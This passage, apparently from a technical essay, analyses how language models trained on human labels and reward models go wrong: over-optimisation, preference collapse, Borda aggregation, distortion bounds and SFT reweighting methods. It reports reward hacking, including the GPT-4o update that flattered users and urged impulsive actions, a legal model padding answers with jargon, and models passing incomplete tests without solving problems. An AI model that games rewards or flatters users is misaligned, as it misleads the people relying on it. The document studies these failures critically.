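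Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but four passes through the same comparisons were no better than one. Making the language model larger didn't make the gold score peak any sooner.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty improved the score no more than stopping training earlier. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

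The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as better, so these comparisons contained no accidental mistakes or disagreement. Over-optimisation still occurred because the proxies were limited in size and data. A misconception shared by human judges would add further error, which the experiment couldn't have revealed because the gold score was correct by definition.

Some of the shortfall is simple selection. If a score is the true value plus independent random error, then picking high scores partly means picking lucky errors. When both parts follow normal distributions, an extra point of score brings on average

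$$\frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of error}}$$

points of value, which is half a point if the variances are equal. This explains gains that are smaller than promised but never an actual decline, as Gao and colleagues point out, so something else must also be going on.

One possible source of error is the change in responses as the model is optimised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, explains that the optimised model may produce responses that were rare or absent among the original comparisons. This problem led Meta to keep collecting comparisons on its latest models. Training also pushes the model towards responses the reward model overrates, so errors that hardly matter in a test on ordinary responses can come to dominate the results.

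Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fit well, though a quadratic curve in d did about as well. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

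*RLHS* (2025) reports a more recent example of this pattern. During standard reward training, users' satisfaction with a chatbot's answers rose steadily, while the answers' real usefulness fell sharply and ended up negative. The users had rated the answers before seeing the results of the advice. When the ratings took simulated consequences into account, usefulness improved substantially.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger failure in a legal reasoning model. On 320 held-out questions, reward training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed near zero during training, so it seems more likely that the proxy had little to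 do with correctness from the start than that training over-optimised a good proxy.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on held-out comparisons, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model is trained against them. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

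### Flattery learned from approval

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

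OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company normally combines several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. People sometimes approve of answers because the answers agree with them, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

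OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and nobody has published a test that separates the causes. The thumbs-up signal probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update on the strength of the other results. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it shared the bias of the new training signal and favoured a model that had learned to please people. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

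### From a 70% majority to near-unanimity

The scoring errors so far have concerned questions with a right answer. When people have different preferences, the same formula turns a majority into near unanimity. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer response B, and the reference model gives the two equally often. The formula then favours A over B by a factor of (0.7/0.3) to the power 1/β.

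| β | Odds in favour of A | Share of responses that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

Only β = 1 preserves the annotators' proportions, and only because the reference model started with an even split. If the labels were already split 70 to 30, SFT would have taught the model that split, and reward training at β = 1 would raise A to 84% because the same majority would be counted twice.

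Developers often use a much smaller β. Meta chose 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models, and at that value the exact solution turns a split of 51 to 49 into odds of about 55 to 1. In practice, training stops well short of the exact solution but moves towards it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this narrowing as "preference collapse".

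Many developers keep only the majority label for each pair of responses before they train the reward model, so a 70% preference enters the data as 100%. The Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum for such a pair taken alone, since widening the score difference always lowers the loss. The reward model also cannot distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

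With more than two responses, it is less obvious whose preferences prevail. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study comparisons that depend on information missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. This may be the annotator's identity, income or mood, or the instructions they were following.

A reward model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule, if it is trained on unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally common, and it can assign any score to each response. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response drawn at random from the pool.

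Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, raising or lowering any single score must make no difference to first order. For each response y this requires

$$\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z),$$

where z runs over the whole pool and a response beats itself half the time. The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of other responses, plus one half for the comparison of y with itself, so it rises and falls with the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

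This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Suppose 60% of people love response A and 40% slightly dislike it, while everyone finds B a little better than C.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Yet B has a higher Borda count than A because it beats C every time. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, training on this reward would make B about 21 times as likely as A.

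Without C in the pool, A would have come out ahead. The ranking of two responses therefore depends on which others the developer sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which near-copies of a response can change the scores of the others. Near-copies are common in samples from language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for B, and their favourite, A, would win.

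Borda's choice has some merit, since nobody minds response B and a developer might well prefer it to one that annoys 40% of users. But choosing B means deciding whose interests count, and here the choice results from the loss function, not from anyone's deliberate decision. The result is harder to defend in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, although the few students who need the information lose far more than the rest gain.

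The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when annotators differ only by ordinary noise, meaning that each response's value varies between them independently and in the same way, with a well-behaved distribution such as the normal. The two rankings can differ when a response matters much more to some people than to others, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Two responses that everyone values equally produce the same 50-50 split as two that divide people evenly into opposing groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it has. Asking each person for more than one comparison can help, and Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two per person are enough under certain conditions.

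A real reward model also has to generalise from one response to another, which can break even the guarantees that Borda offers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This happens when that pair has little effect on the overall fit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness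 model and 25% for the model trained on both.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that is very helpful and very harmful then gets a wide distribution, and the developer can rank responses by the low end of their distributions. Ranking this way cut the rate from 25% to 13% with the better of two versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers measured only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on the new scores.

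### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how common such disagreement is in two datasets that developers use. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this standard, annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone training on it would have missed much of the disagreement.

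The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 divided pairs in each dataset, and three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The table gives the main causes other than refusals.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
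| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or from prompts with more than one reasonable reading. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made the better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word reply listing considerations and a 53-word reply saying that it depends on the person. In MultiPref, a further 20% of divided pairs involved two ways of refusing a request. The samples are small and the classifiers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but model mistakes clearly explain a minority of the cases.

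Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and compared their scores on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A reward model that reflected disagreement would score divided pairs almost equally. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, still scored one response clearly higher. The average difference was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when the division was deeper, with strong preferences in both directions.

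Looking for small score differences would not have helped a developer find the divided pairs in the researchers' tests. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen agreed one. The standard models they trained got between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's made little difference.

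Predicting a distribution worked better. One version gives each response a mean and a variance, uses them to estimate how likely annotators are to call a pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one, and is trained to match the proportions they chose. Another predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if it is likely to get both 1s and 5s. The best results were 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 above comparable standard models, with similar accuracy at picking the preferred response. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.57 but was much less accurate at picking the preferred response, perhaps because it ignores ties and the strength of each preference.

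With a score of 0.65, about a third of such pairs are still the wrong way round. That score may help a developer decide which prompts to check more closely, but it would be a poor basis for removing divided pairs automatically.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, one widely used judging prompt produced a winner for 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the compliant response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On ambiguous prompts, responses that covered more than one reading scored an average of 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked what the user meant scored 6.9. A developer who filters labels with such a judge would tend to discard replies that ask for clarification, such as which Cambridge the user means.

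### How much average value can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the result can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users get half of what they could have had.

In their setting, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter, written here as η, sets how reliably users pick the response they value more. If a user values one response at 1 and another at 0, they pick the first 73% of the time at η = 1 and 99.3% of the time at η = 5.

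Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. The proof imagines a small minority who get a value of 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, and a majority who get a tiny value from everything else. The sizes of the groups are such that every comparison comes out 50-50. The special response is then worth 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but nothing in the data identifies it. The bound grows with η because a strong preference can hardly be more reliable than a moderate one that is already near certainty.

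Standard reward training does worse than this bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the bound. When it must stay near the reference model, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η.

For example, suppose η = 10 and there are three responses, D, E and F. One user in 5,000 values E at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values F at 1, D at 0.1 and E at 0. Suppose also that F appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as D or E, so their scores depend almost entirely on how often they beat F. Both nearly always lose, but E wins about 2.5 times in 10,000, because a few users prefer it, and D wins only 2.2 times. The reward model therefore scores E above D. This would be harmless if the language model could switch to F, but the reference model almost never produces F, and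 the limit on divergence prevents the switch. Training moves the language model to E, although users value D 500 times as much on average.

Gölz and colleagues instead recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't compress the comparisons into scores. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same distance of the reference model. The researchers prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. In the earlier example with A, B and C, it would choose A.

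Their exponential result needs the compared responses to look very different from the reference model's own, as they acknowledge, and they leave open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in 2026 in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The 2026 paper assumes that the developer clips the rewards, limiting extreme scores. It measures the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference model. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times B. With no mismatch, it is proportional to η, which is the best any method can do apart from a constant factor.

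In the example, B is at least 10.8, because the reference model produces D about half the time and the comparisons include D about once in 100,000. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that reward training doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

The two papers are compatible, and together they give developers a practical reason to collect comparisons on the reference model's own responses instead of reusing someone else's comparisons. Both analyses are limited to one prompt at a time and don't cover the difficulty of generalising to new prompts. "Decent" in the reply's subtitle refers only to the average, so a method can be decent in that sense and still serve a minority badly.

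### Checking answers instead of scoring them

A developer can do without a reward model when a program can check whether an answer is right. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an open coding model from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. After SFT, the team used reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts, choosing tasks whose answers a program could check. They say this spared them from training a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal.

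The checks vary with the task. In JetBrains's own set of coding tasks, the reward is the fraction of tests the program passes. For mathematics, software compares the final answer with the known one, and for structured output it checks whether the response has the required format. In a simulated office with a calendar and email, software replays the model's actions and compares the outcome with the correct one. Kojic and colleagues also list a language model that grades free-form answers among the system's components, so the system still relies partly on opinion.

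A check with a correct reference answer avoids the judges' misconceptions, and flattery doesn't affect its score. But it measures only part of what makes a response good. A program that looked for "Canberra" in answers to Question 1 would score the short and padded answers equally, so they would keep their original ratio of two to one. With β at 0.25, the value would reach 0.93, compared with 0.96 for accurate scores. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, and a model trained long enough on incomplete tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem.

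Such checks also do not cover the questions on which people disagree most. Mellum 2's reinforcement learning covers code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge. Open-ended conversation and refusals appear only in the SFT data, so the model's behaviour in those areas still depends mainly on the labels.

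## Changing what maximum likelihood copies

Developers who still depend on labels can keep the supervised loss and change its target, the distribution the loss pulls the model towards. To do this, they need information about which labels are worth copying. That information may come from the model's own predictions, a judge, a program that checks answers or a stronger teacher model, and the method is only as reliable as its source.

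### The target behind a loss

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, published by Xie, Ban and colleagues in June 2026, describes many of these methods with one formula. At each position in a label, the target is

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta + (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde\pi.$$

Here δ puts all the probability on the observed token, γ is the weight given to that token, and π̃ spreads the remaining probability over the alternatives. Ordinary SFT sets γ to 1. Label smoothing, an older technique, sets it slightly lower and divides the rest equally among all tokens in the vocabulary. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts sets γ to one half and uses the predictions of a frozen copy of the model for the other half.

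Many methods just multiply a token's loss by a weight w between 0 and 1, without mentioning alternatives. Xie and colleagues prove that this is the same as mixing in the model's current prediction. A network gives each token k a score and converts the scores into probabilities p_k. When the loss has target Q, its gradient with respect to the score of token k is p_k − Q_k, so training lowers the scores of tokens that are more probable than the target wants. The weighted loss has the gradient w(p_k − δ_k), where δ_k is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the others. Setting the two equal gives

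$$Q_k = p_k - w\,(p_k - \delta_k) = w\,\delta_k + (1 - w)\,p_k.$$

Suppose a label reads "Summer is warmer because of the Earth's tilt", and the model has only three candidates for the last word. The table shows the target under ordinary SFT, with a weight of 0.1, and with a teacher (described below).

| Next word | Model now | SFT target | Target with weight 0.1 | Target with weight 0.1 and a teacher |
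|---|---|---|---|---|
| tilt | 10% | 100% | 19% | 47% |
| distance | 70% | 0% | 63% | 35% |
| orbit | 20% | 0% | 18% | 18% |

With the lower weight, the loss pulls the score of "tilt" up by 0.09 instead of 0.9. The target also moves, because it includes the model's latest prediction. If every label is "tilt", the model will eventually learn to predict it, but at first it learns a tenth as fast.

### Weights on examples and weights on tokens

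A developer can also weight whole examples. The AlpaGasus filter gives each entry a weight of 1 or 0, and GRAPE does the same to candidate responses based on the probability the base model assigns them. If the weights stay fixed, a perfectly trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its weight times its share of the labels. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer to Question 2 a weight of 1 and the misconception a weight of 0.2. The weighted shares are 0.30 and 0.14, so the judge's weights alone raise the correct answer's probability from 30% to 68%.

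In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which needs no judge. DFT weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it, and treats that weight as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example above, "tilt" would get a weight of 0.1. Wu and colleagues' equations confirm this weighting, although Shen and colleagues list the weight as one minus the probability, which would be the opposite method. Wu and colleagues also point out that DFT inverts focal loss, an older technique that emphasises hard cases.

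Wu and colleagues derive the method by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning in which the model samples a response and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label exactly. The SFT gradient equals the gradient of that procedure with each match multiplied by 1/π(y|x), so matches with low probability under the model get a large weight. Multiplying by the probability cancels this factor. An unlikely match is also sampled correspondingly rarely, however, so its large multiplier is already offset on average, and SFT's gradient with respect to the observed token's logit never exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they blame the factor for excessively large gradients.

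The stronger justification is what the weight does to the final distribution. A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself. DFT therefore maximises the average probability of the labels, where SFT maximises the average logarithm. If we treat each response as a single token, the average is

$$\sum_y P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x),$$

and it is highest when the most common label gets all the probability. DFT thus builds a majority vote into the model, much as sampling near temperature 0 does afterwards.

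GEM, a 2025 method for preserving variety, has the opposite effect. In Xie and colleagues' formulation, the loss has a second term that pushes the model away from q, a sharpened version of its own predictions in which each probability is raised to the power 1/β, with β below 1. The gradient becomes q_k − δ_k. Its average over many labels is zero when the sharpened distribution equals the label distribution, so the model itself is then proportional to P_data raised to the power β. With β at 0.5, the model is as varied as an exact copy of the label distribution sampled at a temperature of 2.

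| Loss | Final shares on Question 1 (short, padded, wrong) | Value on Question 1 | Value on Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| DFT | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0 |
| GEM, β = 0.5 | 47%, 33%, 19% | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Neither method uses any information about which answers are right. GEM's small gain on Question 2 comes from flattening the distribution, which raises the probability of any minority answer, including "Sydney". GEM is useful for keeping alternatives available for creative work or later reward training, and a developer can undo the flattening by sampling at temperature β.

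### DFT on mathematics and code

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from a public mathematics dataset and sampled 16 answers to each test problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On several hard benchmarks, SFT lowered scores while DFT raised them. The pattern held on programming problems, with smaller gains. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 on HumanEval before training, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT.

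The comparison between DFT and SFT sampled outputs at temperature 1, where an SFT model reproduces the full spread it has learned. A lower temperature might therefore have given the SFT model some of DFT's advantage without any change to training. The trained models' predictions fit the majority-vote account, since DFT pushed some tokens in the training data towards very high probabilities and others towards very low ones. The low-probability tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which a writer can often replace without changing the argument.

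Weighting by the probability of the whole response doesn't work. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so its label has almost no effect. In Wu and colleagues' test, this version left the average at 15.8%.

DFT did even better when a program selected the labels. The researchers had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of 100,000 problems and kept about 140,000 that the program had marked correct. Ordinary training on these answers averaged 24.0% and DFT averaged 35.4%, slightly above a standard reinforcement-learning method at 32.0%. In this setup, the model's confidence only affected which answers training favoured among those that already had the right result.

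### When the label is the lesson

A label token may have low probability because it is noise or an arbitrary choice of words, or because the model hasn't learned what the label is meant to teach. DFT reduces the token's weight in both cases. A correct fact that starts at 1% probability gets a hundredth of the usual weight, while an answer to which the model already assigns a probability near 100% gets almost full weight.

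Wu and colleagues found this problem on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. SFT raised the model's score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT reinforces existing beliefs, and they recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts. DFT's failure to teach new facts did not detectably protect what the model already knew, although Gekhman and colleagues found that fitting unknown facts damages old knowledge.

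*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that DFT is unstable on some tasks. It adds a penalty, with strength λ, for departing from the base model. If the label is always "tilt", the base model gives that word a 10% probability, and λ is 0.1, training raises the probability to about 91% instead of 100%. The penalty limits how far the model can drift, but it adds no knowledge, because the anchor is again the model's prior.

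Xie and colleagues' own method, Target-SFT, keeps DFT's weight and gives the remaining probability to a mixture of the model and a teacher:

$$\tilde\pi(k) \propto p_k^{\,1-\eta}\; p_{T,k}^{\,\eta}.$$

The teacher's probability for token k is p_T,k, and η sets its influence. In the earlier table, the teacher gives "tilt" 80% and the other words 10% each, with η at 0.5. The mixture then gives "tilt" 41%, and adding the label's own share brings the target to 47%, up from 19%. When the model gives the label a low probability, the target now depends on the teacher's predictions as well as the model's own. This would not help if the teacher's predictions reflected the same misconception.

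### Ten settings

The researchers compared these targets on two mathematics datasets and one medical dataset, using seven models in all. "Weighted" is DFT's loss, and "distillation" mixes the label with the teacher's full distribution in fixed proportions. Each figure is the average percentage of correct answers across a field's benchmarks.

| Dataset | Model | Before | SFT | Weighted | Distillation | Target-SFT |
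|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.3 | 13.0 | 24.2 | 17.8 | 26.9 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 23.9 | 37.3 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| OpenR1 | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.3 | 18.3 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| OpenR1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.9 | 19.7 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 41.2 |
| OpenR1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
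| Medical | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.9 | 33.0 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 37.7 |
| Medical | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.8 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

Weighting by the model's own probability beat SFT in eight settings and lost by more than eight points in the other two. It's hard to see how a developer could have predicted those two losses. On OpenR1, whose labels are verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1, weighting doubled the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model's score and hurt the larger one. Xie and colleagues suggest that stricter imitation works better when the labels are close to the desired answers, but that doesn't explain why two models differ on the same labels. In the last row, where SFT made a fairly capable model worse, weighting mainly made the decline smaller.

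Target-SFT came first every time, though by only 0.2 and 0.3 points in two settings. It had an advantage over SFT because its teacher was usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had been through another round of training. In the OpenR1 test of the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers also sampled differently. They used a temperature of 0.7 and cut off unlikely tokens for the distilled and Target-SFT models, but used a temperature of 1 for the SFT and weighted models. This difference probably explains some of Target-SFT's nine-point lead over SFT in that test.

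The comparison with distillation is fairer because both methods used the same stored teacher predictions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on NuminaMath, the best of the four distillation proportions that Xie and colleagues tried gave 30.8%, while their three values of η for Target-SFT gave 34.3% to 38.1%. In a test on OpenR1, fixing the trust in each label at one half gave 39.1%, and varying it with the model's probability gave 41.2%. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from the mixture, and varying the trust added about two points.

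### Should some tokens take priority?

Shen and colleagues argue that unequal weights should be the normal way to do SFT. They propose a priority function, Φ, that reshapes the data towards an ideal distribution:

$$P_{\text{ideal}} \propto \Phi \cdot P_{\text{data}}.$$

Shen and colleagues note that small, carefully chosen datasets can rival much larger ones, which suggests to them that most training tokens contribute little. They also argue that common, easy tokens use up the training signal before the model learns the rare ones that decide whether an argument works. That claim is right only about the easy tokens' combined effect. When the model gives the correct token a 99% probability, the gradient on that token's score has a magnitude of 0.01. At 1% probability the magnitude is 0.99, so it takes 99 of the easy tokens to match one hard one. Fluent text may well contain that many easy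 tokens, but Shen and colleagues don't measure this.

They propose suppressing easy tokens and amplifying critical ones, which is nearly the reverse of what DFT does. The weight they list for DFT is wrong and would make DFT support their case, so the error hides this conflict. Either approach can work, depending on why a token is hard for the model to predict.

Shen and colleagues distinguish hard selection, which keeps or drops each token, from soft weighting, which can express finer differences but is more sensitive to errors in its estimates. Some methods also use negative weights to push a model away from false or toxic text. Negative weights don't fit the formula for Q. With a weight of −1, the target for a token at 10% would be −80%, which no distribution can match, so training keeps lowering the token's probability until it reaches zero. Shen and colleagues note that such updates can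 damage a model's general abilities.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. Scoring tokens one at a time can remove the connecting words and intermediate steps that hold an argument together. A token that is hard early in training may be easy later, so weights fixed in advance become outdated. If a reference model supplies the weights, the trained model can't easily become better than the reference at judging quality. Most seriously, many methods treat a model's confidence as a sign of quality, but confidence can be high for fabricated content. Shen and colleagues call this "blind leading the blind". Using factual labels or running code avoids this problem, but costs more and covers fewer subjects.

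### Filtered labels as a reward

SFT on filtered data has a closer connection to reward training than the DFT argument suggests. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective. Let μ be the distribution that produced the candidate responses, and let R be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that doesn't. The objective is the probability that the model's response would pass:

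$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\left[1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right].$$

The only part that depends on the model is the sum of μR log π, which is the log-likelihood of the responses that passed. Increasing it raises a lower bound on J.

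The lower bound can be far below J. Suppose a filter removes "Sydney" from the answers to Question 1. A model that copies the remaining answers in their two-to-one ratio always passes, so J is 1, and the bound is 0.995. A model that always writes "Canberra" also has a J of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it never gives the padded answer.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce an auxiliary distribution q, which stays close to the current model. The same inequality then gives

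$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\left[1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

with equality when q and π are the same. In training, each label gets the weight q/μ. The developer rarely knows μ exactly, and the version in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) divides by a reference model's probability instead, with the weights clipped using the values 0.2 and 1.8. If training starts from the reference model, every weight begins at 1. A correct but unlikely token therefore gets its full weight at first, which DFT would deny it. Later the weights favour whatever the model has learned fastest.

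The benchmark results are mixed. Qin and Springenberg compare their 32-billion-parameter model with s1.1-32B, an ordinary SFT model of the same size. Both models were trained on about 1,000 examples.

| Test | Ordinary SFT | Importance-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025, part I | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.6 | 64.1 |

AIME is a mathematics competition with 15 questions in each part. The ten-point gain across both parts of the 2024 contest is three questions, and the loss in 2025 is one question. These differences are little evidence that either method is better.

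The proof is more useful than the scores because it shows that all the information about quality is in R, the filter. If the filter accepts everything, any model that gives only answers the annotators could have written has a J of 1, so the objective doesn't distinguish the right explanation of summer from the wrong one.

### Inferring a reward from the labels alone

Reward models normally learn from comparisons. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) instead learn a reward from demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They look for the reward whose optimal policy, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, makes the labels most probable.

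The procedure samples a response to each prompt from the language model, trains a reward model to score the label higher than the sample, and then trains the language model on that reward. It treats the label as the preferred response and the sample as the rejected one, so nobody has to compare them. This only makes sense if the demonstrator usually does better than the model. On Question 2, if the model already gave the right explanation, the procedure would mark its answer as the rejected response against 70% of the labels.

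Nor does the reward necessarily add anything to SFT. If it can take any value, a perfect fit is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and the best policy for that reward is P_data, exactly what SFT would have copied. A response scores well if annotators give it more often than the reference model does, whatever its true value.

Li and colleagues get a different result by limiting the reward. In their example, a reference model gives three responses equal probability and the dataset contains only the third. SFT gives the third response all the probability. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, the reward-based policy gives it 79% and each of the others about 11%. Limiting the reward keeps some probability on responses that happen to be missing from a small dataset, whether they are useful or bad.

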